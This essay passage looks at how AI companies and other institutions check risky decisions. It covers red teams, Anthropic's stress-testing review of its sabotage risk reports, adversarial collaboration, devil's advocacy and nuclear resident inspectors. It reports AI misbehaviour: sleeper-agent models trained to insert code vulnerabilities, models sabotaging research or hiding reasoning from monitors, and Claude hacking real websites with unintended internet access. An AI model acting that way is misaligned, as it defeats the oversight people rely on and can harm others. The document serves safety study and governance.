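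Here a decision changed, and the change probably made the service safer, although Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report a retest. It is harder to judge whether the flaw would have been found without the red team. The flaw was a well-known type and had little to do with AI, so a routine check for outdated software might have caught it.

Red teams are best placed to get ordinary security flaws fixed. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that these flaws are usually reproducible, explainable and easy to grade by severity. Harmful content is more subjective, and testers who find a prompt that produces it may not know how often it will do so or why. Even if a red team counts how often an image generator shows a male boss, someone still has to decide what share would be acceptable. Red teams reporting security flaws are in a similar position to the hospital pharmacists, who could settle most disagreements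 with a reference book, an option the ethics consultants lacked.

Microsoft kept its red team but closed its Ethics and Society team in March 2023, just as new AI products were giving the red team more to do. The red team may have survived partly because it asks less of managers. It identifies risks, and product teams have the staff and budget to deal with them. A manager can accept a report about an outdated component without reconsidering whether the product should exist.

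### Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team

Anthropic's stress-testing team tests arguments as well as software. Evan Hubinger, who leads the team, called it a "second line of defense" in his 2024 talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*. The first line is the staff who measure what a model can do and build safeguards against its misuse or misbehaviour. The stress-testing team reads their reports and looks for flaws.

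Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, gave internal reviewers a formal role. The 2024 version required feedback from internal teams on every report about a model's capabilities or safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then made the final decision, so the reviewers could only advise.

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hubinger wrote that one of the team's core responsibilities was to find any place where Anthropic might be making a safety mistake, and he asked readers for suggestions. He promised to read them all but said he probably wouldn't reply to any, to avoid revealing anything private. Outside critics can therefore reach someone inside the company, but they may never learn whether their advice changed anything.

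The team also studies what it calls model organisms, by analogy with the mice that biologists use to study disease. Researchers deliberately build a model that misbehaves, or look for situations in which an existing one does, and then study it. For its "sleeper agents" work, the team trained models to insert vulnerabilities into code under particular conditions, and found that standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

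Hubinger gives two reasons for deliberately building dangerous models. If a company argues that its tests would catch a dangerous model, researchers can check whether those tests catch one they have built. If nobody can make a convincing argument that a powerful model is safe, concrete examples of misbehaviour might persuade people to pause or take other drastic action.

Anthropic uses existing Claude models to help develop new ones, and its alignment researchers worry that a misaligned model could sabotage that work. In a test reported in January 2026, an in-house audit caught all three models that researchers had deliberately altered and did not flag either of the two benign ones.

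This evidence is encouraging but weak, because it comes from only five models. An audit that caught only half of such models would still catch three out of three one time in eight. The people who altered the models worked for the company whose audit they were testing. A model that became misaligned by accident might behave quite differently from one altered on purpose. The result also doesn't measure how much the auditors' inside access helped, which would require giving other auditors the same models with less access and comparing how many they caught.

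### The review of the 2025 sabotage report

In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, as practice for the argument it expected to need for more dangerous ones. Sabotage here means misaligned actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, such as deliberately spoiling research on how to control its successors. Anthropic focused on Claude Opus 4 and judged the risk to be "very low, but not completely negligible".

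This conclusion relied partly on the company's monitoring and security, and partly on three claims about the model:

- It was unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks during complex tasks, even when told to.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one interaction to the next.

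Each claim is specific enough for a red team to challenge. The evidence for the second claim included tests of whether the model could do something harmful without a monitor noticing. The model did poorly, but the report acknowledged that better prompting might noticeably improve the results. A low score can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers didn't try hard enough, and a good reviewer should ask which.

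In August, the company sent its draft to the stress-testing team and to METR, the outside evaluator. Daniel Ziegler and Hubinger wrote the internal review. The company gave them access to every passage it planned to remove from the public version and asked them whether the removals were appropriate. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the project, a member of the report team says the internal reviewers checked the facts and independently repeated much of the analysis, "basically writing a critique".

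The reviewers of Anthropic's sabotage risk report agreed with its overall risk level, but they disputed some of its framing, doubted parts of its argument and evidence, and suggested improvements for future reports. In the accompanying announcement, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) write that they largely but not entirely agreed with the criticisms. They thought more discussion might have resolved some of the disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting for a consensus.

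Anthropic published the critique alongside the report, which is a good sign of the reviewers' independence. Google, by contrast, tried to take its employees' names off the language-model paper. The critique's agreement with the report about the risk level is harder to interpret, because people who work at Anthropic might share its assumptions. But METR, which had no financial relationship with the company, reached the same conclusion, so the reviewers' ties to Anthropic are probably not the main reason they agreed.

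Bowman and colleagues say that drafting the report and the two reviews led them to substantially revise their account of the possible dangers. The work also supported changes to how the company trained its models, intended to make the models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. The announcement doesn't separate the contributions of the internal stress-testing team, METR and the report's drafters, so it is unclear what the internal team added.

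The easiest change to trace seems to have started outside the company. Anthropic's training had applied some pressure that probably discouraged Opus 4 from revealing harmful information in its reasoning, and several of the report's arguments depended on reading that reasoning. Anthropic acknowledged internal miscommunication about this, which became clear only when METR asked questions. Employees with complete access to the facts may still share a mistaken belief about them, and an outsider who needs everything explained has a better chance of exposing it.

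Anthropic moved away from this kind of training in its next models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but the problem evidently persisted. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, lists the exposure of models' reasoning to grading pressure among the problems the company disclosed. In terms of the red-team cycle, Anthropic had made a fix in 2025 but still needed to retest it.

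The pilot also shows little about what happens when reviewers reject a conclusion. Opus 4 was already in use, and the company's policy did not yet require this kind of report for it. By the time the report was finished in late October, Anthropic had released Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which the report did not cover. The reviewers could improve the argument and influence later practice, but they had no pending release to delay.

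The report estimated that one possible improvement, automatically monitoring most internal use of the models with the power to intervene, could cut the risk by more than a factor of ten. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July includes a plan to collect logs of all critical AI-development work and have AI systems search them for problems. That is a significant step from proposal to policy, though it doesn't show that the reviewers caused it or that the company has finished the work.

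### The reports of 2026

The stress-testing team continued to review risk reports in 2026. Anthropic's February report on Claude Opus 4.6 again rated the risk of sabotage as very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave the team access to the text it left out of the public version, and the team drafted a review, which METR (2026) received while preparing its own. Anthropic again gave the team the text redacted from its April risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would ask reviewers to comment on the redactions.

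These documents show that the role lasted and that its holders kept their access, but they contain much less evidence about its influence. A draft review can contain a serious objection or only small corrections, and reviewers' access to a redacted passage doesn't show whether anyone restored it after they complained.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also introduced a 24-hour review of the model's alignment before staff could use it more widely as an agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself). The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use inside the company. Anthropic acknowledged that long tasks were difficult to test in so short a time. A day may be enough to catch a model that misbehaves often, but even skilled reviewers can't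 reproduce a task that runs for several days in that time.

Anthropic had an instance of its Mythos 5 model review a draft of its August 2026 risk report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The company gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, then asked whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything. After 24 minutes, the model produced a review that described the section it examined as candid and largely faithful.

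The review also contained serious criticisms. One part of the report was more reassuring than the full record justified, and a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. The company had also removed all details of an incident that was, according to the review, especially informative about the model's alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time. It still published the report with the review included.

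A model that can read an entire company's messages in minutes has an advantage over a human reviewer, but it is made by the company whose products it is judging. It also can't resign, talk to a regulator or push for an answer at the next meeting unless the company arranges it. Its criticisms are useful because people can check them against the documents, but its general endorsement deserves much less weight.

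According to the same review, senior staff disagreed over whether to raise the company's rating of misalignment risk from very low to low. The company raised it, citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. This is evidence of real deliberation and a changed decision, but the review doesn't identify who argued for the higher rating, so the change can't simply be attributed to the stress-testing team.

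### What the employer controls

A red team can test only what it knows about and has permission to examine. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological-weapons requests did not run on the platforms that contractors used to give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated roughly 133 million exchanges. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse when it looked back, but it had not considered these platforms in its February 2026 risk report, so a reviewer could have checked every claim in the report and still missed the gap.

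Anthropic's tests had a similar problem. Mowshowitz notes that Claude had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, including three incidents in which it hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review. Red teams need some freedom to look for systems that nobody has listed as a risk, and that freedom is harder to grant than permission to attack a finished product.

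The employer also chooses the standard that a finding has to meet. Anthropic's policy once set its threshold for novel biological weapons at models that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. In May 2026 the company changed the threshold to models that could functionally substitute for scarce human experts. Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that the new wording better tracks the danger it is worried about. That may be true, but the August report concluded that its models might provide significant help and still fell below the new threshold. A red team that proved significant help would have refuted the company's old safety claim but not its new one.

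The employer also controls the red team's results. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe five cases from more than 80 operations but do not say how many findings product teams fixed, postponed or rejected. Anthropic has been more open, but it did not publish a separate stress-testing report on whether Opus 4 had crossed a capability threshold, and shared it with METR instead. METR (2026) later found that one section of the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Readers might never have seen this criticism if only employees had reviewed the report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance, gained authority in April to request outside reviews of such reports, but according to Mowshowitz it had not requested one for the August report.

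Finally, managers can decline to fix a problem the red team finds. They may have good reasons, since red teams raise false alarms and some fixes aren't worth making. But a red-teamer has few options when managers reject a warning. In February 2026, Anthropic expanded its channels for reporting breaches of its scaling policy and added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach. These channels help when a manager breaks the rules, but they do little for someone who thinks a decision is dangerous even though it follows them.

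For these reasons, having a red team is weak evidence of how safe a product is. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed the practice and argued that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". They accepted that companies might use it effectively in private. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether the testing is effective until someone publishes the findings, fixes and retests.

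In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic set a goal of having an internal red team that is better at finding ways to misuse its models than all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. The company had presumably not met that goal at the time, so employees' greater access had not yet given them a clear advantage over a large group of motivated outsiders. Anthropic could compare the two groups fairly by testing both against the same safeguards over the same period and having someone who doesn't know which group sent each finding judge whether it is real. The company has promised to grade its progress on its published safety goals openly, but says they are not hard commitments.

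## Adversarial collaboration and assigned dissent

Anthropic's internal reviewers and the staff who wrote its 2025 sabotage report never resolved all their disagreements, and the company published both views. In an adversarial collaboration, they would also have agreed in advance on a test of the disputed points. Two prominent attempts, one about AI risk and one about consciousness, clarified the questions considerably, but hardly anyone changed sides. Asking a colleague to play devil's advocate takes less effort. Experiments suggest that this is often better than no criticism, but that people think more freely when they believe the critic sincerely disagrees.

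### Kahneman's procedure

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed adversarial collaboration as an alternative to the usual academic exchange of critiques and rejoinders. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) tried the method on one of Kahneman's own disputes and drew up eight suggestions for others. They believed the method was new, but *Erratum* (2001) acknowledges that Edwin Locke had already worked with two rival researchers in a similar way.

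The dispute concerned Linda, an imaginary woman who studied philosophy and cares about social justice. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found that most people think Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This must be wrong, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Ralph Hertwig suspected that people were misreading the word "and", which can also join two separate groups, as in "friends and colleagues". He proposed the clearer wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement" and predicted that the mistake would disappear, while Kahneman predicted that it would persist.

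The two sides first find a prediction on which they differ. Each side then states which results would change its mind, at least somewhat, and how it would interpret a result it didn't expect. A neutral arbiter, in this case Barbara Mellers, records these statements so that nobody can misremember them. The arbiter also controls the data and settles arguments about the design. Everyone publishes together, with separate discussions if they still disagree. If one side stops cooperating, the arbiter may publish with the other.

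The protocol also tells both sides to expect an inconclusive first study. Each may then propose one more experiment, because people tend to think of improvements once they see a result they dislike. Mellers asked different groups of students how many of 100 women like Linda fitted a description. These were the average answers:

| Experiment | Other categories each student judged | Bank tellers | Hertwig's wording |
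|---|---|---|---|
| 1, designed jointly | One | 24.6 | 40.2 |
| 2, proposed by Hertwig | None | 21.4 | 21.8 |
| 3, proposed by Kahneman | Five | 14.3 | 22.8 |

Kahneman's prediction held in the first and third experiments, and Hertwig's held in the second. Nobody had expected the other categories to matter. Hertwig accepted that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the conjunction fallacy, and Kahneman accepted that the fallacy disappears under some conditions, but they still disagreed about why. According to FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, a 2021 replication found the fallacy again with Linda and no support for Hertwig's explanation. The replication probably failed to reproduce the results for a second character, James.

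### A dispute over a safety test

Suppose a company tests its new coding agent by giving it a set of tasks and having an automated reviewer check the work for deliberate sabotage. The reviewer finds none. The release manager considers the result conclusive, believing the reviewer would catch 95% of any sabotage. A safety researcher thinks the reviewer would miss at least a fifth, which would make the result much weaker evidence.

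The two sides first need to check that they disagree about the same thing. The researcher may accept that the reviewer catches crude sabotage and doubt only that it catches well-disguised sabotage. If so, the test should use disguised examples. The arbiter could be someone from another department with no stake in the launch date. She could ask engineers who report to neither side to write 60 disguised examples of sabotage and hide them in ordinary work.

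The manager and the researcher then agree on what each result will mean. If the reviewer misses six or fewer, the researcher withdraws the objection. If it misses seven or more, the manager delays the release until someone improves the reviewer. The chance of six or fewer misses is

- about 97% if the reviewer really misses 5% of sabotage, as the manager believes
- about 3% if it misses 20%, the lowest rate the researcher thinks likely.

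A side that is right therefore has at most about a 3% chance of losing through bad luck. If the true rate is 10%, the test would produce six or fewer misses about 61% of the time, so they would learn little from it. The two sides should decide beforehand whether to test more examples if the result is close to the cutoff.

Any such threshold is partly arbitrary. *Students’ motives for restricting academic freedom*, an adversarial collaboration about why students support restrictions on speech, calls its own 20% benchmark for a problematic level of support "necessarily somewhat arbitrary". But setting a threshold in advance is much better than letting a manager set it after seeing the result, with a launch due the next week.

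A worse danger is that both sides accept a test because it threatens neither of them. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from another adversarial collaboration, warns that compromises can lead to tests of peripheral predictions. In this case, the researcher should refuse the test if the engineers' examples look nothing like what a capable agent would do.

The procedure also assumes that the two sides are equals, which they rarely are inside a company. Kahneman's arbiter can publish without a participant who refuses to cooperate, but an employee usually can't publish without a manager's agreement. The nearest equivalent would be a rule that the arbiter sends the result to whoever approves releases, even if the manager objects.

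### Forecasting catastrophe

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on a much larger question, whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about this and 11 skeptics. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. All the concerned participants were experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and members of the effective altruism community had suggested them. The participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for the sources of their disagreement over eight weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives these medians:

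| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first forecast | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, final forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

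The gap shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. This is weak evidence of persuasion, because many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments made during the project, and the median of 11 forecasts is just the forecast of the person in the middle.

The institute found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main problem, though there was some. One reader of the results pointed out that the skeptics, in summarising the concerned group's position, left out its first point, that survival requires many things to go right.

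The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change people's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, the page for the project's data and code, explains how cruxes are scored using an invented forecaster, Eve. Eve puts the risk of catastrophe at 3% whether or not a major cyberattack happens first, so the cyberattack question scores zero for her. One of the strongest real cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown.

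Even so, one of the best cruxes was expected to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. That sounds like a failure, but a short calculation shows why no single question could easily do much better. Let P be someone's current forecast, q the chance they give to a "yes" answer, and P₁ and P₀ their forecasts after a "yes" and a "no". If they are consistent,

P = qP₁ + (1 − q)P₀.

P₀ can't be negative, so P₁ can't exceed P/q. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.12% and gives some event a 10% chance could therefore raise their estimate to at most 1.2% after seeing it. To reach the concerned group's 20% in one step, the skeptic would have to see an event they had given at most a 0.6% chance.

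The project did show fairly precisely where the two groups disagreed. Both thought very capable AI was likely this century, and they had fairly similar views on whether it would eventually do severe harm. They disagreed mainly about how quickly things would change. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the example of the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The skeptics also put less trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds, which suggests that their views rested only partly on arguments.

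Most of the questions won't resolve until 2030. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* summarises a 2025 review of an earlier tournament from the same institute. Superforecasters in that tournament had given only a 9.7% chance to AI benchmark results that then happened, which is a reason to trust the skeptics' sense of how fast AI is progressing somewhat less. But the other group in that tournament also badly underestimated AI progress, and a wrong forecast about benchmarks doesn't show that the same person is wrong about extinction.

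### Two theories of consciousness

Theories of consciousness are easier to test than forecasts for 2100. The Cogitate Consortium tested two of them against each other. According to global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), people become conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts it widely. Integrated information theory (IIT) ties consciousness to how strongly a network influences itself, and its proponents expect to find the right kind of network mainly at the back of the brain.

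*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The consortium showed 256 people clear pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and recorded their brain activity in three ways, including with electrodes inside the brains of 34 epilepsy patients. Proponents of both theories had agreed beforehand on the predictions and on what would count as failure.

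Supporters of GNWT had predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. The first burst occurred, but in the main analysis none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both bursts. Poor equipment is not a convincing explanation, because the same method detected responses to vanishing pictures in visual areas. Supporters of IIT had predicted that certain areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the picture was visible, but the consortium found no lasting synchrony. IIT's supporters have a better excuse, since only 12 electrodes were in the relevant early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

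Both theories also passed some tests, but the passes are less informative than the failures because the consortium used a lenient rule. Success on one feature, such as telling faces from objects, could be enough to avoid failure.

The consortium wanted neutral teams to collect and analyse the data, but the separation was incomplete. ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* lists Melanie Boly as a proponent of IIT, a principal investigator at one of the sites that recorded from patients, and a methodological adviser. She probably couldn't have changed the main results much, because the study had several sites and a published analysis plan, but a company copying the design should separate these roles more strictly.

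The paper gave no verdict and included each side's own interpretation. IIT's proponents concluded that the results supported their overall claim and that sparse electrodes quite possibly explained the missing synchrony. Outsiders were also divided. The New York Times (2025) reports that 124 experts had signed a letter calling IIT pseudoscience and arguing that the experiment didn't test its fundamental claims. Ferrante and colleagues partly accept the second criticism, since they tested where in the brain each theory's supporters expected to find consciousness, and a theorist could change that location without changing the theory's mathematics.

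The project took seven years. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* objects that such projects are too slow and expensive for a field with more than two dozen theories, especially if theorists revise their theories afterwards. This is a strong objection to using the method for every dispute, but not to using it for a few important ones.

### Minds and questions

Early in the project, Kahneman told the Cogitate team not to expect the results to change anyone's mind, according to Monash Lens' *How does consciousness work?*. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports slightly more hopeful results from a wider survey of 29 researchers who had taken part in 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

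The 34% probably overstates how many people changed their own minds. Respondents were asked whether "either of you" had shifted, so a researcher could answer yes when only the opponent had. Nobody thought the results favoured the opponent's view over their own, and five complained that the opponent hadn't shifted far enough. Of the 87 people contacted, nobody from an abandoned project replied.

There is better evidence that adversarial collaboration improves the questions. Most of those surveyed rated the work above their other projects, and none rated it below, though they were judging their own papers. Cogitate showed that there was no agreed way to weigh one failed prediction against several successful ones. A later project on consciousness, described in *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, has each side register its predictions and will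 score them with an agreed statistical method. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that Cogitate's more important lesson was about measurement, which none of the theorists had set out to test.

It may not matter much to a company if the two opponents never agree. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told The New York Times that the best one can hope for is that "other people may change their minds". In the sabotage example, whoever approves the release most needs to learn something, and may have no theory to defend.

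Developers have come close to adversarial collaboration without using it. OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published joint safety research in August 2025, in which they tested each other's models. A rival has a good reason to look for faults, but commercial rivals don't necessarily disagree about any particular claim. The remaining disagreements about Anthropic's sabotage report would have suited the method better, because both sides already knew the evidence and disputed specific parts of the argument.

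### The devil's advocate

Most teams can't run a formal study for each decision, so they may ask someone to argue against the plan. This role is called "devil's advocate", after the official the Catholic Church once appointed to argue against canonizing proposed saints. Management researchers have compared the technique with ordinary expert advice and with "dialectical inquiry", in which someone builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions.

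In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, a 1984 experiment, participants recommended strategies for a company described in a business case. They received an expert's advice, a devil's advocate's critique or a dialectical inquiry, either in writing or on videotape, while a control group worked without these aids. Participants couldn't question the critic, and the critic couldn't correct their misunderstandings, so the experiment tested the effect of receiving criticism more than the effect of working with a critic.

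Early experiments on devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry had conflicting results, and Charles Schwenk pooled them in a 1990 meta-analysis. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk report that in past research both techniques improved group performance compared with expert advice that involved no conflict. The choice between the two seems less important. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro studied 25 groups and found that those with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to write their plans than those using dialectical inquiry.

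These experiments don't show whether it matters that the critic is pretending. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, and her colleagues tested this directly in work published in 2001. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes the design. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and saw arguments that the researchers had written but attributed to other members of the group. Two of these members agreed with the participant that the award should be low. The third also agreed in some groups, but in others argued for a high award, either sincerely or as a devil's advocate at the experimenter's request.

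The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical arguments, so any difference had to come from what participants believed about the person making them. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted these thoughts, separating participants' own ideas from repetitions of what others had written. Sincere dissent led participants to consider more possibilities, while the devil's advocate mostly led them to think of more support for the view they already held.

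In a second experiment, the team measured the number and quality of participants' solutions. It also varied whether participants knew the devil's advocate's real opinion, and whether that opinion matched the assigned one. The sincere dissenter still did better. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that nobody can really argue with someone who is pretending. A devil's advocate has no belief to defend or give up, so colleagues may treat the exchange as a formality.

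The two sets of experiments are compatible. The management studies compared criticism with no criticism, while Nemeth compared two kinds of critic. She measured thoughts and solutions rather than the quality of a final decision, so the difference she found was in deliberation. Real disagreement doesn't always improve deliberation. In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus found no benefit from it in groups where each member held only some of the relevant facts.

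The experiments also lacked much of what matters in a workplace. Nemeth's dissenter had no better arguments than the devil's advocate, whereas someone who truly doubts a safety test will probably spend longer looking for its faults, which suggests that the experiments understate the value of sincerity. But participants didn't have to work with the dissenter the next day, and the dissenter didn't risk losing a job.

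### Whether to appoint an advocate or hire a dissenter

For a decision as serious as releasing a dangerous model, a team should find someone who really disagrees and give that person the job of objecting. Colleagues will take the objection seriously because it is sincere, and the assignment protects the person who makes it. Some staff at Ghent University Hospital who kept quiet for fear of blaming a doctor might have spoken up if raising doubts had been their duty that week.

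The team may not need to hire a dissenter. Before a meeting, it can ask each member to write down privately how likely the safety test is to miss something serious. If most answer 2% and one answers 30%, that person is the natural choice to argue the opposing case. If everyone answers 2%, they may all be right, but they are poorly placed to check, and it is worth paying an outsider with a different estimate. An appointed devil's advocate is a reasonable substitute when the decision is smaller and looking for a real dissenter would take longer than fixing a mistake.

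Disagreement alone doesn't qualify someone to be an embedded skeptic. Someone who would object to any release gives managers no reason to listen to a particular objection. A good interview question, drawn from Kahneman's protocol, is what result would change the candidate's mind, and the manager should have to answer it too.

A sincere dissenter may also stop disagreeing, either because of better evidence or because of capture. If someone who once answered 30% answers 2% a year later and can point to the evidence for the change, the team has learned something. If they can't, the team probably now has a devil's advocate rather than a sincere skeptic, and should look for someone else who disagrees.

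## Resident inspectors, bank examiners and who pays the auditor

If a sincere skeptic gradually comes round to the team's view, one remedy is to replace skeptics on a schedule. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rotates the inspectors it stations at power plants. Bank regulators station examiners inside large banks and restrict some of them from taking jobs there afterwards. Charnock and colleagues cite both industries as precedents for embedding evaluators in AI companies. They are good precedents for giving evaluators access, but there is little evidence that rotation or job restrictions prevent capture. Much better evidence comes from Gujarat, India, where researchers ran a randomised trial of a new way to choose, pay and check pollution auditors. The auditors became far more honest, and the factories polluted less.

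### A federal inspector at every plant

Until 1978 the NRC sent inspectors to plants from regional offices. These inspectors spent only about a quarter of their time on site, and much of that reading records, according to GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors*, a 1983 report by Congress's audit office. In 1978 the agency began stationing resident inspectors at the plants full-time. By late 2024 it had 119 of them at 57 locations, according to NRC's *Benchmarking*.

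Resident inspectors visit the control room, read the operators' logbook, watch tests and repairs, and check that the plant has fixed the problems it recorded. The NRC says they also ask plant employees about safety concerns and sometimes inspect at night or at weekends. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the plant's owner must give them "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular employees, once they pass the security and radiation checks. The owner must also make sure staff don't announce an inspector's arrival.

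An inspector who finds a serious problem tells the plant's operators and the NRC's managers. The agency then decides whether to take enforcement action, which can include fining the owner or suspending its licence. Inspectors don't run the plant or shut it down themselves. Under the NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), significant findings also generally lead to further inspections.

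The agency has strict rules about favours. Its conduct manual from the early 1980s barred inspectors from eating out with plant staff, though they could accept a TV dinner during an inspection. One regional inspector who took free tickets to a show from a utility employee lost 30 days' pay and the right to inspect that plant.

Rules about favours don't help much if an inspector slowly gets used to a plant's faults. One resident inspector told GAO that some inspections, such as those for cleanliness, were subjective, and asked, "how 'clean' is 'clean'?" An inspector who sees only one plant has little to compare it with when making such judgments.

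### How long an inspector may stay

The NRC has made at least five changes to its limit on how long a resident inspector can stay at one plant. The table draws on GAO, Callan's *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (1997) and, for the latest change, Safford's *Staff Requirements* (2025).

| Date | Limit at one plant | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
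| By 1980 | 3 years | Fear of lost objectivity |
| 1981 | 5 years | Trouble recruiting and keeping inspectors; no sign of lost objectivity |
| 1984 | None | GAO's advice that forced moves were costly and unnecessary |
| 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity, a fresh look at each plant, and experienced staff for other offices |
| From 1998 | 7 years, at first as a pilot | Lower relocation costs |
| 2025 | 10 years | Continued difficulty filling posts |

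The agency has mostly relaxed the limit to save money or fill posts, and no measurement of objectivity seems to have guided any of these changes. In 2025 the commissioners asked staff to assess the ten-year limit's effect on recruitment and retention, but not on objectivity. They may still have been right to extend the limit, because inspectors can't find faults if their posts are vacant. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) reports that seven resident offices fell below 90% staffing that year.

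The limit is also weaker than it looks, because since 2024 the NRC has allowed inspectors to serve several tours at the same plant, even back to back. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) investigated an inspector who had finished one tour, worked for several years on matters involving the same owner, and then taken a post at the owner's neighbouring plant. It found no violation but criticised the agency's inconsistent guidance.

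There is little evidence on whether limiting inspectors' time at one site helps. Callan wrote that the five-year limit had contributed to objectivity, but gave no figures. GAO reported that the NRC had found no significant problem with objectivity, while acknowledging that its tests were limited. Canada had kept two inspectors at each plant for about 20 years without making them move, and its regulator had not identified any potential cases of lost objectivity. More recently, the NRC compared itself with other US agencies and concluded that none of them was concerned about the objectivity of its on-site staff. Most of the Department of Energy's representatives stay at one facility for their whole career.

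This is weak reassurance, because a captured inspector gives the plant little to complain about and sends headquarters few awkward reports. An agency could easily fail to notice the capture.

The drawbacks of rotation are easier to see. Inspectors told GAO that it took one to two years to get to know a plant thoroughly, which is 20–40% of a five-year tour but 10–20% of a ten-year one. Some said that after a couple of years, they began to see patterns in isolated faults that revealed deeper problems. Forced moves can also make people quit. When the NRC began ordering regional inspectors to live near plants, the share of reactor inspectors it lost each year rose from 3.5% to 17%.

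Yet inspectors often left long before they reached the limit. In November 1997, when the limit was five years, the average resident inspector had spent 1.4 years at the current plant, and the average senior resident 2.1. About 22% had left the programme in the previous fiscal year. If they had kept leaving at that rate, the share lasting five years would have been

0.777⁵ ≈ 28%.

The agency was therefore probably losing more plant knowledge to ordinary turnover than to the limit, although the prospect of a forced move may have caused some of that turnover.

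The NRC could test for capture directly by comparing the faults a resident inspector reports each year with those that visiting inspectors find at the same plant. If residents missed more of the visitors' findings the longer they stayed, that would be good evidence of capture. A count of the resident's findings alone wouldn't be enough, because inspectors get better at finding faults as they learn the plant, and a well-run plant has fewer faults to find.

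### Watching the inspectors, and their managers

The NRC also uses remedies that don't require inspectors to relocate. Its *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* requires resident inspectors to spend at least a week each year inspecting another site. This is a simple way to remind them how clean other plants are.

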